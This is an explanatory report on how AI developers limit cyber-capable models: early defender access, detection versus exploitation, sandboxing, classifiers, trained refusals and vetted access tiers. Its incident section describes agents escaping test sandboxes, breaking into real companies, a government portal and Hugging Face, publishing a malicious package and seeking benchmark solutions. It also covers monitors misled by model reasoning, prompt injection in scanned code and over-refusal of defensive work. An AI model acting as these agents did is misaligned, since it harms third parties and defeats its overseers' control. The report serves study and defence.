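Differential access means giving defenders a capability earlier than everyone else, or in a fuller form. A developer might let maintainers of important software use a new model for some months before its public release. Or it might let everyone scan code but let only vetted testers build exploits, a policy that depends directly on distinguishing detection from exploitation.

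The case for giving defenders early access is that they need time more than attackers do. The National Academies expect AI to favour attackers in the near term, because defenders have to coordinate repairs across teams and avoid breaking working systems. In the longer term, they think continuous AI-driven defence could shift the balance towards defenders. In June 2026, Anthropic predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos Preview within six to 12 months, and might release them without safeguards. Early access was meant to let defenders use that interval.

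One objection is that the interval will be short. The National Academies say controlled access may provide time but is unlikely to last because the technology spreads quickly. The print-server attackers needed only an open-weight model.

Early access also leaves out most defenders. Project Glasswing began with about 50 partners and added about 150 in June, but Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced tools. The schools in the print-server attack are typical of those left out. They run software that others write and have few people to install updates, so they benefit only if their suppliers have access and the schools install the resulting fixes in time.

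The backlog of unfixed flaws weakens the case further, because a head start in finding flaws helps only if someone fixes them before the head start ends. After seven months, Anthropic's open-source reports contained far more flaws than had been fixed. Giving maintainers more help might therefore do more good than giving another group of scanners access.

Schneier disputes that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models do. If he is right, restricting detection does little to hinder attackers. The argument for restricting exploitation was stronger when Mythos Preview appeared, because it was then well ahead of public models at exploiting flaws.

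### When the line matters

Limiting a tool to finding vulnerabilities, without exploiting them, reduces harm most when the code's owner scans it privately, can repair it quickly and can get the fix to users, and when writing an exploit would still take an attacker a lot of work. A browser maker checking an unreleased version comes close to meeting these conditions. An outsider who obtained the report would have to get past several layers of defence, and the developers would probably have fixed the flaw by then.

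The distinction between finding a flaw and exploiting it matters much less for a web application with a missing permission check, because describing the flaw practically describes the attack. It also matters little for software that nobody maintains, or for equipment that owners update once a year, because attackers have plenty of time to develop even a difficult exploit. When anyone can scan the code, as with open-source projects, an attacker may use a detection-only tool to find flaws and another model to exploit them.

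Restricting exploitation can also hurt defenders. In Heldt and colleagues' study, repairs often stopped the first attack but failed against another. Defenders who are not allowed to build exploits will find it harder to discover such failures before an attacker does. A company choosing which of several hundred updates to install first would also benefit from testing exploits. In both cases, an exploit confined to an isolated copy of the system may prevent more harm than another list of suspected flaws.

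## Accidents with agents that can exploit, and how agents are confined

Running exploits only on an isolated copy is safe as long as the isolation holds. In 2026 the isolation failed several times, and agents built by Anthropic and OpenAI broke into outside organisations' live systems during testing and training, although nobody had asked them to attack a real target.

### Anthropic's capture-the-flag exercises

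On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and entered systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own evaluation runs for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three incidents involving six runs and three models.

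All three happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by Irregular, an outside testing company, where the model must break into a fictional company's machines and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. Each prompt described the exercise as a simulation with no internet access, but set no limits on where the model could look. Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about the set-up, and the machines could in fact reach the internet. The models kept their safety training but ran without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic uses in its public products.

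Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target, whose name matched the web address of a real company. In four runs it found the real company and broke in. It extracted credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. According to a later assessment by Anthropic, it also deleted records. In every run, Opus 4.7 eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but carried on. Twice it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

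Claude Mythos 5 found a document telling the fictional company's developers to install a software package that did not exist. It wrote a malicious package with that name and published it on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The model needed an email address to open a PyPI account. It searched for a phone number to register an address with, tried to obtain money to pay for the number, and finally found a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked.

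The package stayed online for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One was a security company's malware scanner, which leaked credentials that Mythos 5 used to enter the company's live database. Early in the run, the model had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the machines gave the year as 2026. It was preparing another package when the session ran out of time.

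An unreleased research model also failed to reach its fictional target. It scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's web application with well-known techniques. Later it noticed that the machine belonged to a cloud account unrelated to the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

### From operational error to alignment failure

Anthropic at first judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure. A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools, and an alignment failure is a model behaving in ways its developers did not intend. On this reading, the models treated real systems as part of the exercise because they had been given false information about the network.

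After a longer investigation, Anthropic changed its view and found a fourth incident, from January 2026, that its first search had missed. In that incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as severe. In the later assessment, Anthropic writes that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based only on what they said they believed. It identifies two problems in the models themselves, which tended to explain away evidence that the internet was real and kept pursuing the task when doing so could cause harm.

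The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Researchers showed separate copies of the model each result from the incident in isolation, and the copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly judged only three results, about 1%, to come from real systems. The researchers also replayed the run from chosen points, adding signs that the internet was real. When they added these signs just before the model committed to publishing the package, the share of replays in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before.

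Mythos 5 abandoned its original upload route only when a message stated outright that the machine was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated place to upload the package in 22% of replays. The research model may have stopped partly by luck, because it continued the attack in most replays.

The two explanations cover different parts of what happened. A closed network would have prevented all four incidents, as Anthropic still maintains. But the open network doesn't explain why Opus 4.7 kept attacking a company it had described as real. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR, an independent AI evaluation organisation, to investigate all four incidents.

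### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's agents had been working on ExploitGym, the benchmark in which an agent must turn a known flaw into a working exploit. The models ran without the classifiers that protect OpenAI's products. Their sandbox had no direct internet connection, but they could fetch software packages from an internal server running Artifactory, which had internet access.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents were trying to cheat by finding the benchmark's solutions. The benchmark has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on a message board they had improvised on the package server.

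There were several warnings. On 26 June, agents exploited an unknown flaw in the package server and gained administrator control. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation but advised that there was no need to stop it. After the server failed on 4 July, investigators found the takeover, and OpenAI rebuilt the server with some restrictions. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had reached the internet again.

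On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. The next day, an agent uploaded a dataset file that made a Hugging Face server disclose its own credentials. Agents then used another exploit to run commands on that server. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Within 13 hours of taking control of one server process, they had administrative access across several computing clusters.

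Most of this activity came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model, accounted for less of it.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. According to Scientific American, the company described an "autonomous agent framework" that carried out many thousands of actions, and its own AI helped detect and investigate the breach. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports about 17,600 recovered actions and five affected customer datasets. Hugging Face found no unauthorised changes to software it had shipped. OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July, a week after the main activity ended.

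### The Medicare portal

The agent that broke into an Australian government portal was researching medical spending for OpenAI and had no security task. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on documents tabled in parliament. In the early hours of 19 June, Australian time, it turned to the portal, which publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

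OpenAI told Services Australia, which runs Medicare, that its model had found how to run commands on the server through the portal's public interface without logging in, according to an email quoted by Information Age. The model read parts of the portal's program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted data, or set up continuing access. The AI Incident Database adds that the agent reportedly bypassed repeated access blocks.

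Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed at that stage, according to *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (SBS News, 2026). *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website* (Forlini, 2026) quotes him calling the situation "obviously unacceptable".

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs, but did not email Services Australia until 10 September. The message went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where staff noticed it the next day. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) for its models' unauthorised access to government websites and for its handling of the response.

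In October, OpenAI disclosed four more incidents, which involved financial, medical and government data. It rated two of them critical, and had taken months to discover or disclose them (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

At least one agent had turned an ordinary task into an attack before the Medicare agent did. In May, an OpenAI agent filling in a spreadsheet could not open some linked files, so it tried to exploit the package server to reach them. OpenAI's review found that training had sometimes rewarded such behaviour. In one case, an agent had to set the time on a post but had no tool to do it. It gave itself full control of the machine, changed the time, and received a positive score.

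### Would a read-only limit have helped?

The table assumes a limit that the agent could not ignore, and uses the seven stages of testing from the first section.

| Incident | Where the harm began | Would a read-only limit have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 and the company with the same name | Stage six, with an exploit against a live system | Yes, but the exercise required exploitation |
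| Mythos 5 and the malicious package | Stage six, when strangers' machines ran the code | Only if it also blocked uploads to outside services |
| Research model and the web application | Stage six, after a scan of about 9,000 targets | It would have stopped the break-in but not the scan |
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | Stage six, first against OpenAI's own package server | Yes, but the benchmark measures exploitation |
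| OpenAI's agent and the Medicare portal | Stage six, when the server ran the agent's instructions | Yes, and the agent could still have read the public statistics |

In the tests of hacking ability, the developers wanted the agents to reach stage five. A read-only limit would have made those tests pointless, so confinement depended on the barrier between the isolated copy and everything else. The Medicare task required only reading, but nothing restricted the agent to reading.

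A ban on exploits would also leave gaps. Logging in with a leaked password is unauthorised access even if it exploits no software flaw, and this is how OpenAI's agents first got into Hugging Face accounts. A scanner that never exploits anything can still probe thousands of strangers' machines, with the risks described earlier for fragile equipment. The agent therefore needs limits on which systems it may contact, which accounts it may use and what it may do there.

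### Telling an agent not to exploit

Instructions are the easiest limit to place on an agent, and they change its behaviour. Anthropic thinks its models would probably have stayed off the internet if the prompts had clearly stated which systems were in scope. OpenAI repeated the ExploitGym tasks after giving its models the instructions and surrounding software from its commercial products. In preliminary experiments, this could reduce the models' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

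However, the effect can fade quickly. Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 incident from points close to a harmful action and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. This table shows how often the model stopped.

| Model turns between the reminder and the action | Share of replays that stopped |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| One | 55% |
| Two | 45% |
| Three | 40% |
| No reminder given | 0% |

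The model was already well into its plan when it received the rule in these replays, so it might follow a rule given at the start more reliably. But the real runs lasted between 10 and 34 hours, long enough for an early instruction to become less effective.

Anthropic also built a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models acted only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so they might behave better on a real network.

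Even a low failure rate may be too high when a developer runs an exercise many times. In Anthropic's first review, six of the 141,006 runs (about one in 23,500) involved a break-in, and those six compromised three organisations.

### Limits that the agent cannot choose to ignore

An enforced limit relies on a program outside the agent that blocks forbidden actions, whatever the agent has concluded about its situation. But that program may have flaws, and an agent that is good at exploitation may find them.

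Removing network access is the most effective limit on an agent that only has to read code. The model can run elsewhere while a controlling program passes its commands into a sealed container, so the container needs no network connection. OpenAI's sandbox failed because its network controls blocked direct connections but left an indirect route through the package server. OpenAI has since removed that server from the research environment and barred high-risk work from reaching the internet directly or through another system. Separate network controls around the sandbox and the wider cluster now enforce this.

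Credentials can limit an agent that has to reach other systems. A repository or database can issue a credential that lets the agent read data but not change it, and then refuse any attempt to write. This limit failed in OpenAI's incident, where agents shared what the report calls a "reader" credential for the package server and a flaw in that server let them exchange it for an administrator's. Read-only access also doesn't limit what the agent learns. If the agent can read a file containing a more powerful password, it can log in with that password, so the credential should cover only the material the task needs.

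A list of permitted tools narrows what the agent can attempt. A code scanner might have tools for opening and searching files, but no terminal. A terminal lets the agent run almost any program on the machine, so a list that includes one rules out very little. Even narrow tools can do more than their designers expected. Some of OpenAI's agents used a public service that takes screenshots of web pages to make requests on their behalf, then read the answers from the images. A tool that fetches a web page can also send information out, because the address it requests can contain data.

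An operator can enforce a scope by routing all traffic through a gateway that forwards it only to listed addresses. This would have stopped Opus 4.7, provided the list identified the fictional company's machines by network address and not just by the company's name. It would also have stopped the research model's scan. It would not necessarily have protected the Medicare portal, because an agent researching medical spending has a good reason to visit that site and the attack used the same public interface as ordinary visitors. To stop that attack, the gateway would also have had to inspect what each request would make the server do.

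When a task requires exploitation, the copy of the target has to confine an agent that may be trying to escape. Many sandboxes are containers, which share the operating system kernel of the machine underneath, so a kernel flaw can let an agent escape. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents adapted a public exploit for such a flaw and took control of the machine beneath their container. A virtual machine adds a barrier because it has its own kernel, and OpenAI now requires one for high-risk or untrusted code. That barrier can also fail. On 9 July, an agent gained full control inside the virtual machine around its sandbox. Outbound network controls blocked it from the internet until it found a way through the package server.

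### Checking actions before they run

A person or another model can review each action before it takes effect. This suits actions that are acceptable in one place and harmful in another, such as running the same exploit on a test copy or on a company's website.

OpenAI tested the automatic reviewer from its coding product on runs from the Hugging Face incident and found it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. Anthropic's equivalent would have blocked two of the company's three main incidents, and the cyber classifiers on one of its public models would have blocked all three. Both companies ran these tests on incidents they already understood. OpenAI says its classifiers would have flagged the agents' work on ExploitGym as unsafe, so leaving them on during the original evaluations would have prevented the company from measuring what the models could do.

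A reviewer that reads the agent's reasoning may accept the agent's mistakes. Anthropic tried a monitor that examines transcripts after the event, but it missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. A reviewer with independent information, such as a list of the test's real addresses, would be harder to mislead.

Someone also has to act on a warning, and OpenAI's staff had seen the June alert but let the evaluation continue. The company now expects its teams to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. It says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), which advises organisations on cybersecurity, recommends live monitoring of agents, logs of their actions, a way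 to halt them, and explicit limits on what they may do on their own.

### Instructions hidden in scanned code

A scanning agent spends most of its time reading text that other people wrote. A language model receives its user's instructions and the code it is examining as one sequence of text, and it has no fully reliable way to tell them apart. An attacker can exploit this through prompt injection, which means putting instructions for the agent in a comment, a documentation file or a library that the project imports. A thorough scanner will read these instructions even in files that a programmer may never open.

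Even when the user asks only for a scan, the damage depends on what else the agent can do. If it can only read one repository and write a report, hidden text might cause it to leave out a flaw or invent one. If it also has network access, the text might cause it to send out passwords it finds in the code. An agent with all of a programmer's permissions could change the software or log in to other systems. This is why Anthropic advises isolating its scanning plugin before examining untrusted code.

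Something similar happened in the Hugging Face incident without an attacker. OpenAI says one cause was that agents left messages for one another, and reading them led other agents away from their assigned tasks. The company plans to train its agents to resist manipulation through unverified channels.

The security company that installed Mythos 5's package had a related problem. Its scanner held credentials for the company's own systems while examining a stranger's software, and the software took them. This happened because the scanner ran the malicious code, whereas prompt injection only requires an agent to read malicious content.

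An operator can reduce the risk by giving the scanning agent a copy of the code with the passwords removed, no network connection, and no way to produce anything except a report. If a second agent uses the report to repair the code, instructions hidden in a scanned file may still reach that agent through the report. A person should therefore approve the second agent's changes, or that agent should work on a separate copy that cannot affect the live system.

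## How developers draw the line inside a model

A company that runs an agent can choose the agent's network, credentials and tools. The developer of a public AI model can't do this for millions of users, and usually can't tell whether users own the code they upload. Developers therefore also build limits into the model and the service around it.

Suppose a user uploads part of a web browser's code and asks for a working exploit. If the developer focused training on other skills, the model may try to write the exploit and fail. If the developer trained the model to refuse such requests, the model declines even though it may be able to write the exploit. The developer can also run a classifier, a separate AI system that checks requests and outputs, and block the exchange when the classifier flags it.

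Developers also publish usage rules. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) banned malicious attacks on computers and networks but supported looking for vulnerabilities with the system owner's consent. A model can rarely check whether the owner has consented, so the technical limits depend mostly on what the user asks for.

### Training a model to repair flaws

Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* presents Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, a security model for vetted defenders. Google says it chose what to teach the model with attackers in mind, investing in fixing vulnerabilities "from the start" and prioritizing this over "offensive capabilities like exploitation".

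The published results fit that priority. On CWE-Bench, an outside test of patching, the model succeeded on 47.2% of first attempts, close to the 47.8% of a more expensive leading model. Google's Chrome security team found the model produced 2.6 times more correct patches than the best commercial models. But Google gave no score for turning a known flaw into an exploit, so outsiders can't tell how much weaker the model is at exploitation. The security company Wiz found the model had higher recall than other leading models on a penetration testing benchmark, which suggests its skills extend beyond patching.

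*Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber* (Popa and Flynn, 2026) describes an earlier model in the series, which Google trained to find, validate and patch vulnerabilities. Google's researchers used it to find a memory flaw in a sensitive production service. The model then wrote an exploit that ran code on the service remotely, worked every time and got past two standard memory defences.

This fits the earlier evidence that exploitation draws on general programming skill. Anthropic did not optimise Claude Sonnet 5, a mid-sized model, for security work, but still based the model's safeguards on how well it did that work. A developer can also leave attack material out of the training data, which matters most for models that anyone can download.

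Google doesn't rely on its training priority alone either. The ordinary Gemini 3.8 Flash has safeguards against offensive use. The Cyber version has looser safeguards, so Google restricts access to it.

### Refusals trained into the model

In August 2026, OpenAI measured how readily its models complied with requests for advanced work such as combining several exploits, bypassing a login and gaining higher privileges.

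| Model | Share of advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with all safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

Daybreak Blue, an access tier for approved defenders, removes the checks that OpenAI runs around Sol but does not change the model. Without those checks, completions rose by only half a percentage point, so Sol's own refusals were enough to stop 98% of the requests. OpenAI had to train a different model to get most of them answered.

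One of OpenAI's examples was a request for a tool to read Chrome's stored cookies on a Mac without triggering the system's permission prompt. These cookies can keep a person logged in to websites. GPT-5.6-Cyber answered, while Sol refused with and without the surrounding checks. GPT-5.5-Cyber also refused, although OpenAI had built it for vetted security professionals.

These percentages measure how often a model responds to a request, not whether the resulting exploit works. Sol refused nearly all the requests in this test, although its ExploitBench results showed that it can build difficult exploits. OpenAI says Sol still refuses penetration testing of production systems, so the difference between the two tests may depend partly on whether a task appears to involve a live target.

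The percentages also don't show whether a refusal was right. A penetration tester and a criminal could send the same request, and a model that completes 95% of such requests helps both. OpenAI relies on identity checks and monitoring to keep criminals from using GPT-5.6-Cyber.

### How a classifier blocks a request

According to The Hacker News, Anthropic sells one model as two products that differ in their classifiers rather than in capability. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026 and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted defenders.

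Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1, explains how this layer works. A small detector called a probe screens all traffic by examining the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. The probe passes any exchange that appears related to cybersecurity to a second language model, which also examines it. The system then combines both results to decide whether to block the exchange.

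To train the classifiers, Anthropic altered examples of forbidden exchanges to resemble the evasion attempts that worried it most, then added attacks generated by automated testers. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which an agent works by itself, because it considers these the main route to widespread abuse.

When a classifier blocks a request on most of Anthropic's products, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user receives a notice. Programmers who connect their own software to Fable 5.2 must set up this fallback themselves, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The classifiers fired consistently in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, so the company concluded that Fable 5.1 performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on such work.

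A developer can replace a classifier without retraining the main model, or loosen it for some users. But someone may find wording that the classifier misses. Anthropic therefore also trains its models to decline dangerous requests and looks for patterns of misuse afterwards. To help find these patterns, it keeps data from Fable models for 30 days by default.

### Anthropic's four categories

Anthropic sorts security work into four categories and has published examples of each. The last column shows how Anthropic intended Fable 5's classifiers to respond.

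| Category | Examples | Fable 5's response |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, wiping data, sabotaging power or water systems, hiding from security software, smuggling out stolen data | Block all of it |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits, raising privileges, moving between machines, escaping a container, finding flaws that other models can't easily find | Block it until better controls can limit it to known users |
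| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other tools can find, testing encryption protocols for research | Allow much of it but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, investigating incidents, taking malware apart to study it, discussing historical flaws | Allow it, apart from mistakes |

Prohibited activities help attackers far more than they help defenders, though some have legitimate uses. For example, a company may hide a harmless program from its own security software to test whether the software detects it. Anthropic blocks this anyway because attackers often do it and the potential harm is high.

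Security professionals carry out high-risk activities as part of their ordinary work. According to Anthropic, whether these activities are legitimate or harmful depends on who is doing them and with what authorization. The classifier has access only to the conversation, where anyone can claim to be a hired tester, so Fable 5 blocked these activities for everyone.

For the same reason, the categories don't follow the distinction between stages five and six. Developing an exploit is high-risk whether the user means to run it on an isolated copy or on a company's website, because the model's developer can't be sure where the user will run it.

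### Blocking by uplift as well as technique

Anthropic restricted exploit work in Fable 5 by technique, blocking the automatic generation of exploits even for publicly known flaws, because attackers can work from public reports and patches. For finding vulnerabilities, the rule depended on uplift, which is what the model would let someone do beyond what other available tools already allowed.

Anthropic wanted to allow Fable 5 to find flaws that many public models can also find, because an attacker gains little from this help while the software's owner gains a chance to repair the flaw. It wanted to block "high-uplift" findings, which would give an attacker something new. These are flaws that other widely available models can't easily find, especially complex ones that normally take a leading expert to find.

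Anthropic also uses uplift to judge the severity of jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. A draft scale rates each jailbreak by how much it adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets the lowest rating, regardless of the other three factors.

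The company illustrates this with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in a widely used logging library that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that revealed Log4Shell just before then, when no other tool could find it, would have been serious, but it would rate zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

A case in June 2026 showed how the two tests can give different results. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users for more than two weeks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Judged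 by technique, the classifiers should have blocked what they let through, even though it gave an attacker no uplift.

Uplift is a sensible measure of risk, but a classifier can't easily apply it. When someone asks a model to look for flaws in a program, nobody knows yet which flaws the program contains or how hard they are to find. The standard also changes whenever another company releases a stronger model, because a finding worth blocking in June might be available from a free model by September.

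### What changed in Fable 5.1 and 5.2

Anthropic soon relaxed the rule for source code, the form in which programmers write software. It let all users look for vulnerabilities in source code with Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, then with Fable 5.1 on 1 September. According to The Hacker News' *Google, Anthropic, and OpenAI Unveil Cyber AI Models, Safeguards, and Access Programs* (2026), Anthropic still expected to redirect "penetration testing, exploit generation, and binary-based vulnerability scanning" to its Opus models.

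A binary is the compiled, machine-readable form of a program that users install. Anthropic treats searching binaries for vulnerabilities as more typical of attackers, who often have no source code, and searching source code as more typical of defenders. This distinction is easier for a classifier to apply than uplift, because the request shows which kind of code the user has.

The rule only roughly separates defenders from attackers. Anyone can download the source code of an open-source program, including someone who plans to attack it. A hospital checking the software in a device it has bought may have only the binary. Anthropic acknowledges that some people have harmless reasons to search binaries.

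Anthropic's own tests suggest that allowing source-code searches in Fable 5.1 gave attackers little that they couldn't already get from Opus 5. The company repeated its earlier test of entry points into open-source programs, this time with about 830 of them. Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, found a flaw in 78.7% of trials, compared with 79.4% for Opus 5. Mythos 5.1 did better than Opus 5 at exploiting flaws, which the public version, Fable 5.1, still blocks. It gained full control of what the program did next on 17 targets, compared with four for Opus 5. In the Firefox exploitation test, Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts and Opus 5 in 131.

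Anthropic's policy also allows Fable 5.1 to go beyond reading code and write inputs that demonstrate a flaw. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI safeguards, ran an automated attacker on 24 files that each contained a known vulnerability. Fable 5.1 identified the flaws and sometimes wrote such inputs, but produced no working exploit. In practice, the line therefore falls between triggering a flaw at stage four and exploiting it at stage five.

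Another company, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours trying to get exploits for publicly documented flaws from Fable 5.1. Its testers never got a complete exploit from Fable alone, but in four sessions they got one by also using a less capable model, which supplied the decisive steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could produce comparable results without Fable.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on 9 November, again describes one underlying model with two sets of safeguards. Fable 5.2, the newest version, still has the main restriction, which blocks penetration testing and exploit generation, according to Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

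### The safety margin

No classifier sorts every request correctly, so a developer has to choose which mistakes to accept. Anthropic blocks some requests that are probably harmless, to reduce the chance of missing a harmful one. It calls these blocks a safety margin.

Suppose a model receives 10,000 security requests, of which 100 are harmful and 9,900 are legitimate. The developer can set the same classifier in two ways.

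| Result | Looser setting | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests stopped | 90 | 99 |
| Harmful requests let through | 10 | 1 |
| Legitimate requests blocked | 198 (2%) | 990 (10%) |
| Share of all blocks that hit legitimate work | 69% | 91% |

The stricter setting stops nine more harmful requests but blocks 792 more legitimate ones, or 88 for each extra harmful request. Under both settings, most blocks affect legitimate users because harmful requests, like flaws in code, are rare. A blocked user may conclude that the classifier is useless, even when it catches 99% of harmful requests.

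The extra nine can matter more than they seem to, because attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of getting through, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. With a 1% chance per attempt, that falls to about 10%. Real attempts aren't independent, and the developer's monitoring may detect repeated ones, but the calculation shows why a developer might accept so many mistaken blocks.

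A margin also means that some jailbreaks gain an attacker little, because they unlock only work that the classifier was blocking as a precaution. Anthropic places the Amazon researchers' result in this group.

For Fable 5, Anthropic set a much larger margin than for any earlier model. It said it expected the mistaken blocks to frustrate users, but accepted them so it could release the model's other abilities widely. After the Amazon report, it trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

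Fable 5.1 kept a wide margin because it was more capable. It still produced fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but more than Opus 5. Anthropic tested both Fable models against an automated attacker that could make up to 400 calls per attempt and revise its approach after each block. They were about equally resistant, so the reduction in false positives doesn't appear to have weakened the safeguards.

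Pogorelec reports that Fable 5.2 made about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Either a looser setting or a classifier better at telling harmful requests from legitimate ones could produce that result. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, which suggests a better classifier. But the 60% figure covers all blocks, so it doesn't show how many legitimate requests the system still stops.

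### Blocked defensive work

Security professionals have complained about these limits on models from several companies. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reported in August that many defenders faced high refusal rates across the leading models. Box, which stores business documents online, objected in *What security leaders should take from the Fable 5 Release* that Fable 5's classifier "doesn't know you're a defender" and detects only a security task. Box expected Opus 4.8 to answer requests for a deliberate search for flaws, while Fable 5 might still apply its full ability to related work such as planning defences.

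Refusals limited Google's comparison of models for defence. Popa and Flynn tested several on the system that scans changes to Chrome's code for flaws before attackers can exploit them, but they left out newer competing models because versions released after Claude Opus 4.6 refused the tasks. Google competes with the companies whose models refused, but it was checking its own source code for flaws it could repair, which is the situation where detection most clearly favours defenders.

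Approved users have run into refusals too. GPT-5.5-Cyber declined about 43% of the advanced requests in OpenAI's test, and security researchers told the company that the model's refusals were persistent. OpenAI responded by training GPT-5.6-Cyber to refuse less. Jared Atkinson, chief technology officer of the security company SpecterOps, said in OpenAI's announcement that fewer unnecessary refusals help authorized researchers "preserve momentum". OpenAI chose SpecterOps as an early customer, so his comment is limited evidence of how other users fared.

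Anthropic has responded by narrowing what its classifiers block. In its tests on real security conversations that another AI model had labeled purely defensive, Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer conversations than Fable 5 but more than Opus 5. The result depends on those labels, which may differ from a security professional's.

The company also offers the stronger model through a product that limits what users can ask for. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced that business customers could run Claude Security on Mythos 5. This helps companies that want to repair their own code, but not those that want to test a patch by attacking the repaired software.

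Better classifiers can resolve only some of these complaints. More training may stop Fable from mistakenly blocking people who are debugging ordinary programs. But when Fable blocks a hired penetration tester, the classifier is working as Anthropic intended. The tester's request may be identical to an attacker's, so Anthropic can't allow one and block the other without knowing who is asking.

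## Who is given access to exploitation

The wording of a request doesn't establish whether a test is authorized, so developers have begun checking who users are before a conversation starts. Applicants to an access program prove their identity and describe their work. The developer then loosens the safeguards on the accounts it approves, so those accounts can get exploits that others would be refused.

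The developer can only assume that people who work in security will mostly use the model for that work. A passport or a company registration doesn't show that a server's owner has consented to having it tested. These documents do make users easier to trace, and developers can remove people who abuse their access.

Developers can also share a model's results without giving users access to the model. Anthropic considers the risk highest when users can prompt a model directly, and much lower when they receive only a patch or an alert. Claude Security works this way, so its customers don't need to join an access program. This works less well for exploitation, because penetration testers have to change their approach as they learn about a target.

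### From Project Glasswing to access tiers

OpenAI started two months before Anthropic. Its *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot on 5 February, alongside the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex.

Anthropic chose the first members of Project Glasswing itself. When it announced the project on 7 April, it named 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and extended access to its Mythos model to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It expected their work to include penetration testing, so members had access to exploitation from the start. Other security professionals could later apply to a separate Cyber Verification Program, which at first loosened the safeguards on Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models but did not include Mythos.

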